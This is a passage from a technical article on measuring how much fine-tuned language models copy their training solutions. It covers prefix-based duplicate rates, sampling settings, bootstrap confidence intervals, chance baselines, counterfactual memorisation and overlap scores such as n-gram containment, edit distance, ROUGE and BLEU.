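Both shortcuts find the longest shared prefix, which gives the right rate only if the divisor is the same for every training solution, as it is when *L* is the length of *y*. If the divisor is the training solution's own length, a shorter match with a much shorter solution can give a higher rate. In the invented example, searching the whole set for the longest shared prefix would return C, which shares five of its 40 tokens (12.5%), and miss B, which shares three of its 12 (25%).

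A prefix tree solves this if each node also stores the length of the shortest training solution below it. At depth *k*, every solution below the node shares at least *k* tokens with *y*, so the highest proportion guaranteed at that depth is *k* divided by the shortest length. The duplicate rate is the largest of these values along the path:

$$d(y) = \max_{k} \frac{k}{\ell_k}$$

where *ℓₖ* is the length of the shortest training solution below the node at depth *k*. In the example, the path runs as follows.

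| Depth *k* | Training solutions below | Shortest length | *k* ÷ shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 12 | 8.3% |
| 2 | A, B, C | 12 | 16.7% |
| 3 | B, C | 12 | 25% |
| 4 | C | 40 | 10% |
| 5 | C | 40 | 12.5% |

The maximum is 25%, at depth 3. This method finds the exact maximum because the shortest solution below a node shares at least *k* tokens with *y*, and every training solution lies below the node where its match with *y* ends. When the divisor is the length of the shorter text, the same walk works with the smaller of *ℓₖ* and the length of *y*.

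### Temperature and the number of samples

The sampling settings can affect the duplicate rate more than any earlier choice. Chen and colleagues don't state which settings they used to measure it. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 on their benchmarks, and a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 in the companion experiment on trained problems. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so a value of 1 removes nothing.

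The same memorised text can produce very different duplicate rates under two ordinary sampling settings. The example in the previous section assumed a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and a probability of 0.99 for each token of a 10,000-token training solution. This gave an expected shared prefix of 99 tokens and a rate of about 1%. The expected shared prefix equals the odds in favour of the memorised token, which are 99 to 1 here. If a single other token has the remaining 0.01, lowering the temperature to *T* raises these odds to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.7, the expected shared prefix is therefore about 709 tokens and the rate about 7%. Adding a top-p of 0.95 removes the other token entirely, because the memorised token's probability already exceeds 0.95, so the model reproduces all 10,000 tokens and the rate is 100%. These numbers are illustrative, and a real model is less regular.

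Merrill and colleagues measured an effect in the same direction in Pythia-12B. For each token the model generated, they found the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in its training data. The average run was 6.2 tokens with ordinary sampling, 9.7 with a top-p of 0.95, and 14.2 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 1.1 it fell to 4.3. The model received no prompt in these tests, so the effect may differ in size when a model solves problems it was trained on. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) explains that at high temperatures, a model that has begun a memorised text is likely to depart from it at random.

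The main measurement should use the settings under which the model's accuracy was measured, because the solutions produced under those settings are the ones whose origin is in doubt. A second measurement with greedy decoding requires only one more solution per problem, but greedy decoding alone isn't enough. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) says it gives an incomplete picture, partly because many deployed models use random sampling.

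Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can also calculate how likely a copy is, without waiting for one to appear. The probability that a generated solution to problem *x* shares at least *k* tokens with the training solution *s* is the product of the probabilities of those tokens:

$$P(\mathrm{LCP}(y,s) \ge k) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

The probabilities must include the effect of temperature and top-p. Summing the probability of matching the first *k* tokens over all *k* gives the expected length of the shared prefix. With several training solutions, the probability of matching any of them for *k* tokens is the sum of the probabilities of their distinct *k*-token openings, because a generated solution has only one such opening. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a related test,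 which counts a text as extractable if the probability of an exact copy reaches a set minimum. Such calculations reveal copies that are too improbable to turn up in 16 samples.

How many solutions to sample per problem depends on the purpose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of problems and a part that comes from random sampling. For *n* problems with *K* samples each, the variance of the average is

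$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where Var(*x*) is the variation between problems in their true average score, and *E*[σ²] is the average variation between samples for the same problem. Only the second term shrinks as *K* grows. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scores and problems of evenly spread difficulty, four samples per problem halve the variance compared with one sample, and unlimited samples could reduce it only by two-thirds. By that formula 16 samples already achieve most of the possible gain, and extra effort is better spent on more problems.

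If a model recites a training solution in 1% of its attempts at a problem, a 95% chance of seeing at least one copy requires about 300 samples. Lowering the temperature would make copies more frequent and the results less noisy, but it would also change the behaviour under study, so Miller advises against using it to reduce variance.

### What an average hides

Consider two invented models, each with 200 generated solutions. The first recites a training solution in full in ten of them and has a duplicate rate of 0.5% in the other 190. Its average is

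$$\frac{10 \times 100\% + 190 \times 0.5\%}{200} \approx 5.5\%$$

The second has a rate of 5.5% in every solution. The averages are the same, but the models behave quite differently.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average duplicate rate | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Median | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Highest rate | 100% | 5.5% |
| Share of solutions above 50% | 5% | 0% |

If the training solutions have 10,000 tokens, the second model repeats about 550 tokens each time and then departs from them. That regularity might come from a fixed opening that the preparation failed to remove, which reading a few solutions could reveal. The first model sometimes recites an entire solution, which the measure is supposed to detect, but the average hides this. Real outputs can be just as skewed. In the tests by Merrill and colleagues, the average run was 6.2 tokens and the longest was 376.

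A report should therefore show the whole distribution of duplicate rates, as a histogram or a few percentiles plus the maximum, and give the share of solutions above a threshold chosen before seeing the results. The 50% in the table is only an example, and a defensible threshold must account for how much solutions overlap without copying. Counting cases over a threshold is common in research on memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed, for instance, report the percentage of fine-tuning examples that meet their criterion at each epoch.

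Correct and incorrect solutions also need separate duplicate rates. As the previous section showed, when few solutions are correct, the overall average can stay under 10% even if every correct solution is a complete copy.

The type of task can change whether correct or wrong answers have the higher average memorisation score. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), which used a different score from the duplicate rate, found a higher average for correct answers than for wrong ones on ordinary tasks (0.392 against 0.356), but a lower average for correct answers on tasks with rare inputs (0.443 against 0.468). The gaps are small, but combining both types of task would hide the reversal.

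Splitting by correctness introduces a further imbalance, because easy problems supply most of the correct solutions. If a model solves one problem in all 16 attempts and eight others once each, two-thirds of its correct solutions come from the first problem. Averaging within each problem first, and then across problems, prevents that problem from dominating the average.

### Confidence intervals

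Sixteen solutions to the same problem are not independent evidence. If the model has memorised a solution to that problem, several of the 16 may copy it; otherwise none will. Miller warns against calculating the uncertainty as if all the answers were independent. When he accounted for related questions in a reading test, the standard error tripled.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for the effect, which survey statisticians call the design effect:

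$$1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

where *n̄* is the average number of samples per problem and ρ is the correlation between samples for the same problem. With 16 samples and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,440 generated solutions carry about as much information as 262 independent ones.

Resampling whole problems accounts for this without estimating ρ. The method is a form of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. The program draws 90 problems at random with replacement from the original 90, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the generated solutions for each problem it draws, recalculates the average, the median or the share above the threshold, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*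 (2025) uses this procedure for groups of related test items, partly because it also works for statistics more complicated than an average.

The ten full copies in the invented example show why the grouping matters. Suppose the 200 solutions come from 20 problems with ten samples each. If the ten copies are spread over ten problems, resampling by problem gives an interval for the share of copies from about 3% to 7%. If all ten come from a single problem, the interval runs from 0% to 15%. The share is 5% in both cases, but the second interval is wider because all the copies come from one problem, and another set of 20 might contain no such problems or several. The effect can be smaller in other datasets. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of the models unchanged.

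To compare a fine-tuned model with the original, or any two models tested on the same problems, the program should draw the same problems for both each time and calculate the difference between their rates. Problems with common openings tend to raise both rates, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared variation. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that calculates intervals and paired comparisons of this kind from the output of standard evaluation software.

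The bootstrap fails when no solution exceeds the threshold, because every redrawn set then also has a share of zero and the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same fault in the usual formula based on the normal distribution. In its simulations, both methods give intervals that are too narrow for small samples. It recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that remains sensible at 0% and 100%. These formulas assume independent cases, and solutions to the same problem are not independent, so they should be applied to counts of problems. If none of 90 problems produced a copy in 16 samples each, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of problems that would do so runs from 0% to about 4.1%. Treating all 1,440 solutions as independent would wrongly lower the upper end to 0.27%.

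## How much overlap to expect without copying

A duplicate rate of 5% may mean that a model reproduces the openings of its training solutions from memory, or only that most solutions to those problems open the same way. To tell these apart, we need to know the baseline overlap, which is how much two solutions overlap when neither can be a copy of the other.

Solutions to the same problem tend to begin alike even without copying. Many restate the question, so the first line of a solution to the pairing problem is likely to contain "six people" and "three pairs". Stock openings add to the overlap. When a single teacher model writes all the training solutions, as QwQ-32B did for Chen and colleagues, they also share its typical phrasing. A model fine-tuned on them learns that phrasing, so its solutions will overlap even with QwQ-32B solutions it was not trained on.

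Separately sampled solutions from one model reuse much of the same wording. In *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling*, Song, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions to competition problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across 16 solutions, up to 97% of two-token sequences and 80% of four-token sequences occurred more than once. With two solutions, over 90% of two-token sequences already did. They wanted to speed up generation by guessing the next tokens from earlier text, so they counted repeats anywhere, including within a single solution. Their percentages therefore can't be converted into rates of shared prefixes, but they show that short matches are almost no evidence of copying.

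### A simple chance model

Take two solutions to the same problem whose writers never saw each other's work. Suppose that, as long as the texts have matched so far, they have the same next token with probability *c*. Then

$$P(\mathrm{LCP} \ge k) = c^k$$

The expected length of the shared prefix is *c*/(1 − *c*) tokens, by the same sum as for a memorised text. With *c* = 0.95, it is 19 tokens.

*c* depends on how predictable the text is. If both solutions come from the same model, *c* at a given position is the sum of the squared token probabilities, because two draws agree when both pick the same token. In the earlier example, with "five" at 0.6, "5" at 0.3 and "people" at 0.1, *c* is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. At a temperature of 0.5 it rises to about 0.65. Lowering the temperature raises the baseline as well as the amount of copying, so both need to be measured with the same settings.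 *c* reaches 0.95 when the model gives one token a probability of about 0.974 and a single alternative the rest.

The duplicate rate uses the best match among several references, which is longer than a typical match. For *n* independent references, the chance that the longest shared prefix reaches *k* tokens is

$$P(\text{longest} \ge k) = 1-(1-c^k)^n$$

Summing this over all *k* gives the expected length of the longest match, which is approximately

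$$E[\text{longest}] \approx \frac{1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}}{-\ln c} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The table gives the result in tokens and as a share of an 8,000-token solution, about the length that Chen and colleagues' models generate. The last column is for a search through about as many training solutions as the researchers used for their main model.

| Agreement *c* | One reference | Best of 10 | Best of 30,000 |
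|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 (0.11%) | 27 (0.34%) | 103 (1.3%) |
| 0.95 | 19 (0.24%) | 57 (0.71%) | 212 (2.65%) |
| 0.99 | 99 (1.2%) | 291 (3.6%) | 1,083 (13.5%) |

Even without copying, going from one reference to ten triples the expected duplicate rate. So if the rate rose with *M* in the experiment on *M*, that alone would not show that the model memorised more. Beyond ten references the growth is slow. At *c* = 0.95, each further tenfold increase in references adds about 45 tokens to the expected overlap.

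At *c* = 0.95, the probability that two independent solutions share 800 tokens is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and searching 30,000 references raises it only to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Under these assumptions, a 10% duplicate rate in a single solution would be strong evidence of copying. An average of 10% is 14 times the 0.71% expected by chance from ten references, so the published bound allows far more overlap than chance would produce.

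### Where the chance model fails

The probability above depends heavily on *c*. At *c* = 0.99, two independent solutions share 800 tokens with a probability of about 3 in 10,000. The experiment with *M* = 10 makes 14,400 comparisons between solutions to the same problem, so if every problem were this predictable, chance would produce between four and five matches of this length on average. If only one problem in ten were that predictable, the expected number would still be about 0.5. A few formulaic problems can therefore produce nearly all the long matches, and applying the average agreement to every problem would make those matches look impossible.

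Agreement also varies along the text. Two solutions to the pairing problem might agree for 30 tokens while they restate the question, then reach a choice between "Call the people A to F", "Number the guests" and a count of line-ups. If only one pair of solutions in four makes the same choice, three-quarters of the matches end there. Real shared prefixes tend to end at such points, whereas the model predicts that the number of matches declines smoothly with length.

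The references are not independent of one another either. If all ten were identical, the best match at *c* = 0.95 would average 19 tokens instead of 57. Ten solutions by the same teacher fall somewhere in between. The estimate for very long matches is still a valid upper bound, because the chance that at least one of *n* references matches for *k* tokens cannot exceed *n* × *c*ᵏ, however similar the references are.

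Merrill and colleagues use the same bound for matches anywhere in the 334 billion tokens of the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models. They assume that 90% of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, roughly as much as a choice among 3.5 equally likely tokens. Under that assumption, almost every sequence of 23 tokens or more in a new text should be absent from the training data. They concede that the assumption may be strong. Solutions to the same problem would need a threshold far higher than 23 tokens. With *c* = 0.95 and 30,000 references, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until about 200 tokens.

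The chance model is most useful for estimating the rough size of a rate and interpreting a measured baseline. If unrelated solutions share their first *m* tokens on average, then *c*, the chance that they agree on the next token, is about *m*/(1 + *m*). An average of 40 tokens therefore implies a *c* of about 0.976. If the same data contain many more long matches than *c*ᵏ predicts, the chance of agreement varies too much to be described by a single *c*, and the measured distribution should replace the formula.

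### Four baselines to measure

The easiest baseline to obtain is the model before fine-tuning. It attempts the same problems with the same sampling settings, and its solutions are compared with the training solutions in the same way. Any overlap comes from the wording of the problem, common phrases or something the model learned before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also changes style. The Qwen2.5 models used by Chen and colleagues normally write short responses, so their solutions will rarely begin like those of the teacher, QwQ-32B, and every habit the fine-tuned models pick up from it will look like copying.

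A fairer version could use a preparatory step from the same preprint. To switch their 0.5-billion-parameter model to long reasoning, Chen and colleagues first trained it on 920 solutions to only ten problems, then briefly applied reinforcement learning. They kept the set small so that the model would change its writing style without taking in much new knowledge. Afterwards it reasoned at greater length but did not outperform the original. A model prepared this way has the teacher's style but has been given no training solutions to other problems, so its overlap on those problems is a baseline for style.

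Solutions from the same teacher that were not used in training show how much overlap the teacher's style produces without copying. The overlap is calculated for each one as if the fine-tuned model had generated it, using the same number of training solutions to the same problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) does something similar with product reviews, comparing two sets of reviews by the same people. The human sets had 58 exact matches, more than the imitations by Claude Opus (11 to 17) or DeepSeek 3.2 (34 to 47) had with the training text. Without the human figure, 47 matches might have looked like copying.

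Unused solutions also allow a sharper test that doesn't need a value for *c*. In Chen and colleagues' run with *M* = 5, a random half of the ten solutions to each problem went into the training data, so the two halves differ only by chance and by whether the model trained on them. If training on those specific texts had no effect, the closest match to a generated solution would be a training solution half the time, counting ties as half. With one generated solution for each of the 90 problems, that share would usually fall between 40% and 60%. A share of 80% would show that the exact texts used in training had influenced the openings. Stock phrases, restated questions and the teacher's style couldn't produce this result, because both halves contain them equally.

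The test is less reliable if the teacher memorised a published solution to a problem. The teacher's solutions to that problem may then be nearly identical, so a copy of one will match the others almost as well. The baseline overlap for such a problem will be unusually high, which is a reason to inspect it by hand.

A model trained without the problem in question is the most direct baseline. The difference between training with and without an example *x* is called counterfactual memorisation, and Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the definition as

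$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = E_{S \ni x}\big[L(A(S),x)\big] - E_{S' \not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'),x)\big]$$

Here *A(S)* is the model that results from training on the set *S*, and *L* measures how well a model reproduces *x*. The first average covers training sets that contain *x*, and the second covers sets that don't. We can take *x* to be all the training solutions to one problem and *L* to be the duplicate rate on that problem. Models trained without these solutions still learn the style and perhaps the method from other problems, so the difference between the averages is the effect of having seen these solutions. Some of that effect may be a preference for a certain approach rather than stored text.

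This baseline takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining. Tiwari and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 50 test sequences, and repeated this for each random seed. Grouping the problems reduces the number of training runs. If 90 problems are split into ten groups of nine, ten extra runs, each leaving out one group, provide a baseline for every problem. Ten runs are practical for a small model and a few hundred solutions. Near-duplicates of a problem have to go into the same group, or the baseline model will have seen almost the same solution.

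The last option is to use independent human solutions, which show how much of the wording is conventional among people who solve such problems. They work poorly for long reasoning, because hardly anyone writes 10,000 tokens of working for one problem, but they can be used for short solutions, final explanations and computer programs.

For any of these baselines, the useful figure is the fine-tuned model's duplicate rate minus the baseline rate, with both rates computed using the same problems, number of references and divisor.

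### Human text can mislead as a baseline

Most published comparisons use human text. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested whether their system solved programming problems by copying. They took its correct solutions to 16 validation problems, which were newer than any of the training data, and found the longest stretch of text each solution shared with that data, ignoring whitespace. They did the same for human solutions. The average stretch was slightly longer for the model, but very long stretches were more common in human solutions. About 3% of human solutions shared a stretch of more than 600 characters with the competition programs in the training data, compared with under 1% of the model's.

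The human figure is high because programmers reuse their own and each other's code. One 805-character block for reading input quickly appears in 1.66% of all human Python solutions. The model's matches were also mostly code for reading input. Li and colleagues then split 50 of the model's solutions into pieces found in the fine-tuning data and saw no sign of copied core logic. This inspection is important because an overlap rate no higher than the human one would not by itself rule out copying. The result covers new problems, whose solutions were not in the training data, so it doesn't show how such a model behaves on problems it was trained on.

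In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) prompted several early language models with passages from human-written documents, drawn from the same source as the training data. Their set of tests, RAVEN, compared each model's continuation with the original one. For models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. Beyond about six words, the models' text had a higher share of new sequences than the human text.

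McCoy and colleagues consider a model's copying excessive only if the model is less novel than the human baseline. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words, but its average novelty does not show this. Repetition in the training data probably caused many of these copies. For example, all three Wikipedia-trained models generated a 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in their training set, which includes 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition.

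Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models and two human baselines. One was the Pile's validation set, which its creators had kept out of training. The other was a set of Reddit posts and scientific texts written after the Pile's collection ended. The table uses the measure described earlier, the longest run of tokens ending at each position that also occurs in the training data.

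| Text | Average run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Human, Pile validation set | 29.9 | 1,000 |
| Human, written after the Pile | 4.7 | 66 |
| Pythia-12B, sampled without a prompt | 6.2 | 376 |

The model seems to copy far less than people do when the baseline is the validation set, but somewhat more when it is the later texts. The validation set was a poor baseline because much of it also occurs in the training data. When its documents were cut to 1,000 tokens each, 2.4% appeared in the training data in full, and 25% shared a 50-token sequence with it. Compared with the later texts, the model's text was less novel for sequences longer than four tokens. For example, 93% of its ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in the human text. Its shorter sequences were slightly more novel than those in the human text, which is the opposite of what McCoy and colleagues had found. Merrill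 and colleagues suggest that the larger models and training sets may explain the disagreement.

A solution supposedly left out of training can cause the same error in a test of a fine-tuned model if the training data contain a copy of it. The copy raises the baseline, which makes real copying look normal. Checking the left-out solutions for long matches with the training set before the test avoids this.

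People also copy on purpose. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured the share of each text in stretches of at least 50 characters that also occur on the web. For human film reviews, the average was over 7%, although the median was zero. Of the 135 human reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from elsewhere. These copies raised the human average, which would have made the models look more original by comparison. The median was barely affected, so it is the safer summary when a few baseline texts may be copies.

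In the same study, Aerni and colleagues made a comparison that doesn't depend on human honesty by asking models to write news articles about real events from before and after the models' training cutoff. Articles about the earlier events overlapped with web text almost twice as much. News articles share many phrases whatever their subject, and the overlap for the later events shows how much comes from such phrases. The comparison approximates training a model without the problem in its data and needs no retraining, although the two sets of events may differ in other ways.

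### Discounting text that is likely under any prompt

It is also possible to estimate a baseline from the model's own probabilities. Tiwari and colleagues start from the observation that a model may complete a training text correctly just because the ending is common. After "The murder was committed by", the name "John Doe" is a likely continuation whether or not the model remembers that sentence. Their prior-aware metric counts a text with opening *p* and ending *s* as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

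$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition is that the model is likely enough to produce the ending after its original opening. The second is that the ending is much more likely after that opening than after others. Tiwari and colleagues estimate *P(s)* by putting 5,000 random openings from the training data in front of the ending and averaging the probabilities. They set *n* for each model using endings known to be easy to predict.

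Tiwari and colleagues applied the metric to the OPT and Llama models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest of these, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the first condition alone would call memorised failed the second. The share was highest for four-token names of people and places. On a set of 50-token endings that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% still failed the second condition. In a smaller experiment with 50 sequences, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, so they recommend it for ranking texts and not as an exact substitute. Their large tests cover only models that had not been fine-tuned, and they leave fine-tuned models for future work.

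For a reasoning model, the natural choice is to let *p* be a problem, let *s* be the first 50 tokens of its training solution, and use other problems from the fine-tuning data as the random openings. Dividing the probability of *s* after *p* by its average probability after the other problems cancels out stock phrases such as "Okay, so I need to find", which are about equally likely after any problem, but it does not cancel out restatements of the question. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a solution opening that mentions six people and three pairs a probability of 0.02 after the pairing problem and 10⁻¹² on average after other problems. The ratio is 20 billion, which looks like extreme memorisation, but a model that had never seen the solution would also mention the six people.

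Comparing two models on the same problem solves this. If a model trained without the pairing problem gives the same opening a probability of 0.015, the ratio between the two models is only 1.3, so training on the solution barely changed the opening's probability. The prior-aware ratio is therefore an easy way to discard stock openings, but a high value has to be checked against a model that wasn't trained on the problem.

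## Finding copying that the prefix measure misses

Suppose a model writes an 8,000-token solution that is identical to a training solution except at token 41, where it has "5" instead of "five". The two share a prefix of 40 tokens, so the duplicate rate is 0.5%, even though 7,999 of the 8,000 tokens match. With ten references and the moderately predictable text assumed earlier, two writers who never saw each other's work would reach about 0.7%, so a nearly perfect copy can score no higher than chance.

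### Why copies split early

Sampling makes early splits common. In the earlier example, the model gives each remembered token a probability of 0.99. Even if it returns to the remembered text after every change, about one solution in three will have its first difference within 41 tokens, and only about one in 3,100 will match for the 800 tokens that a duplicate rate of 10% requires. Training on several solutions to a problem creates even more places to split, since the model may start with one solution and switch to another at a phrase they share.

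After one changed token, the model can return to the remembered text. The problem statement and the other 40 tokens are the same as in training, so the remembered continuation may still be the most probable. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes long outputs of this kind from earlier research, which reproduced the original texts almost exactly. The model can also never return to the remembered text. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) calls the token where generation shifts from memorised to new text a divergence point. The duplicate rate is the same in both cases.

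Other measures distinguish the two cases. Over 8,000 tokens, the model in the example changes about 80 tokens and returns to the training solution after each change. Its average duplicate rate is only about 1.2%, but 89% of its 12-token sequences also occur in the training solution. The longest unbroken match anywhere in the solution is about 490 tokens, or 6% of its length.

A high duplicate rate is still strong evidence of copying. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) calls reproducing a sufficiently long stretch of training data overwhelming evidence that the model memorised it. The rate takes little compute, and anyone can check it by finding the first difference between two texts. The measures below are mainly useful when the rate is low.

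### One pair of solutions, several scores

Take the training solution to the pairing problem, which begins "Call the people A to F", and suppose the model generates this:

> Call the six people A to F. A can pair with any of the other five. Four people are left, and the first of them can pair with any of the other three. The last two form a pair. That gives 5 × 3 × 1 = 15.

The model has added "six" and replaced "remain" with "are left". The table compares the scores for this near copy with those for the paraphrase from the first section that begins "Number the guests 1 to 6". Every word, number and symbol counts as one token, and the comparison ignores capitals and punctuation.

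| Measure | Near copy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rate (divided by training solution's length) | 4% | 0% |
| Longest common substring (divided by shorter length) | 61% | 8% |
| 5-gram containment | 80% | 0% |
| 12-gram containment | 57% | 0% |
| Edit similarity | 94% | 22% |
| ROUGE-L | 98% | 33% |
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 87 | 0 |
| Same equation after normalising | Yes | Yes |
| Judge's expected label | Copy | Depends on the instructions |

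Every measure except the duplicate rate detects the near copy, but only the equation clearly links the paraphrase to the training solution. The judge's labels are those expected from a careful reader and did not come from a real model.

### Matches that start anywhere

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of tokens that two texts share, wherever it starts. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides the length of this run by that of the shorter text and counts the output as memorised if the ratio reaches a chosen threshold. In the near copy, the longest run is 28 tokens, from "and the first of them" to the end, which is 61% of the shorter text's 46 tokens.

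This measure finds passages that the model copied late in its solution, such as a final explanation. It misses copying with frequent small changes, because each change ends the matching run. It also needs its own baseline. Two 8,000-token texts have 64 million pairs of starting positions, so a chance match of a given length is much more likely than with the prefix measure, which only counts matches that begin at the first token.

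*Apertus* (2025) measured such a baseline directly. It included Project Gutenberg books in the training data between 1 and 128 times, held out another group, and compared substring and ROUGE-L scores across the groups. Scores for the repeated books stayed at the level of the unseen ones. For a fine-tuned model, unused teacher solutions could serve as the unseen group.

A copying measure can tolerate small changes by joining matching runs that are only a few tokens apart, then keeping only the long blocks. *Extracting books from production language models* also builds long blocks of near-verbatim text, because strict equality is too demanding for outputs of thousands of tokens. Its procedure misses some real copies in exchange for fewer false alarms.

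### Shared sequences of tokens

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, define 12-gram containment as

$$\frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

where *G₁₂* is the collection of all 12-token sequences in the generated text and *R₁₂* the same for the reference, both counted with repeats. The near copy has 37 such sequences, and 21 of them occur in the training solution, which gives 57%. A changed token spoils at most 12 sequences, so containment recovers quickly after a split. With *n* = 5 each change spoils fewer, and the score rises to 80%.

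Containment is a good first check. A program can store all the sequences from the training solutions and look up each generated one, which is much faster than comparing every pair of texts in full. The program can also pool all the training solutions to a problem to find a generated solution pieced together from several of them. But containment ignores the order of the matching sequences, and with a small *n* it mostly measures common phrasing, like the repeated four-token sequences that Song and colleagues counted.

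A check that uses a single *n*-gram length can miss copying. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), no question in one test set shared a 13-word sequence with the training text, yet 28.6% of the 8-word sequences in one of its questions occurred there. As a control, the model's developers planted 28 training passages in test questions, and the check found a 13-word match for every one. For reasoning models, one could plant training solutions with a known share of tokens changed and find the share at which the measure stops detecting them.

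Ding and colleagues used containment to ask whether coding models solve tasks by recalling published code. In each of 186 tasks, a model had to build a whole program from a written specification, without internet access. Each task was based on a public code repository that the model might have seen in training. Ding and colleagues compared one attempt per model and task with the original code. The three models with the most high-overlap tasks were these:

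| Model | Tasks above 50% containment | Tasks above 75% | Solve rate above 50% minus solve rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |

Ding and colleagues conclude that high overlap is far from a guarantee that the model solves the task. A program has to pass every hidden test, so one mistake in otherwise recalled code can make it fail. The differences don't show whether recall helped, because groups of 24 to 30 tasks leave a standard error of about 10 points on each, and the high-overlap tasks may be easier or harder than the others.

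Comparing models helps show whether high containment comes from recall. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of tasks, close to Fable 5's 65.3%, and its containment never exceeded 14.4%. A good solution therefore doesn't have to look like the original, so containment above 75% is hard to explain without recall. AlphaCode's developers also had to check more than overlap counts, since most of its matches were routine code for reading input.

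### Counting the edits

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The near copy needs three edits, one for "six" and two for "are left". Dividing 3 by the length of the longer text, 48 tokens, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 94%. A related measure, Indel, counts a substitution as two edits, a deletion plus an insertion.

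*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* counts a text as extracted when its edit distance from the original is at most a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% of the text's length, the solution that differs only at token 41 would easily count as a copy.

Edit distance handles scattered changes well but not large additions. If a model copies a 4,000-token solution and then adds 4,000 tokens of checking, the similarity is at most 50%. Moving a copied passage also counts as many edits. Edit distance is also slower to compute, because the standard method fills a table with one cell for every pair of tokens, which is 64 million cells for two 8,000-token solutions. At that length, the 14,400 same-problem comparisons in the run with *M* = 10 would need about 920 billion cells. It makes sense to compute containment first and use edit distance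 only on the suspicious pairs.

A low edit similarity doesn't rule out memorisation either. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compared 100,000 texts generated by OLMo 2 13B, each with its closest match in the data used for the model's later stages of training. Memorisation seemed negligible when measured by Levenshtein and Indel similarity. But trivial differences between texts had lowered the scores of examples that, according to the paper, any reasonable person would call memorised.

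### BLEU, ROUGE and the Minerva test

ROUGE-L and BLEU are standard scores for comparing generated text with a reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this subsequence by the length of the reference gives 45 ÷ 46, or 98%, for the near copy. Because gaps aren't penalised, two texts can get a moderate score just by sharing common words. For example, the answer-recall solution from the first section, which starts from 720 line-ups, still gets 20%.

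BLEU combines the shares of the generated text's one-, two-, three- and four-token sequences that also occur in the reference. It takes their geometric mean and lowers the result if the generated text is shorter than the reference. For the near copy:

$$100 \times \left(\frac{45}{48} \times \frac{42}{47} \times \frac{39}{46} \times \frac{37}{45}\right)^{1/4} \approx 87$$

The paraphrase scores zero because it shares no four-token sequence with the training solution. Both scores are easy to compute with standard software, but shared phrasing raises them, so they need a baseline from the same teacher.

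Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made early use of BLEU on mathematical solutions in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They studied Minerva, a language model further trained on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They sampled 256 solutions to each of 5,000 test problems in the MATH dataset from the 62-billion-parameter version, then compared the correct ones with the dataset's own solutions. For 160 problems (3.2%), at least one correct sample had a BLEU score of 80 or more, and these tended to be short solutions.

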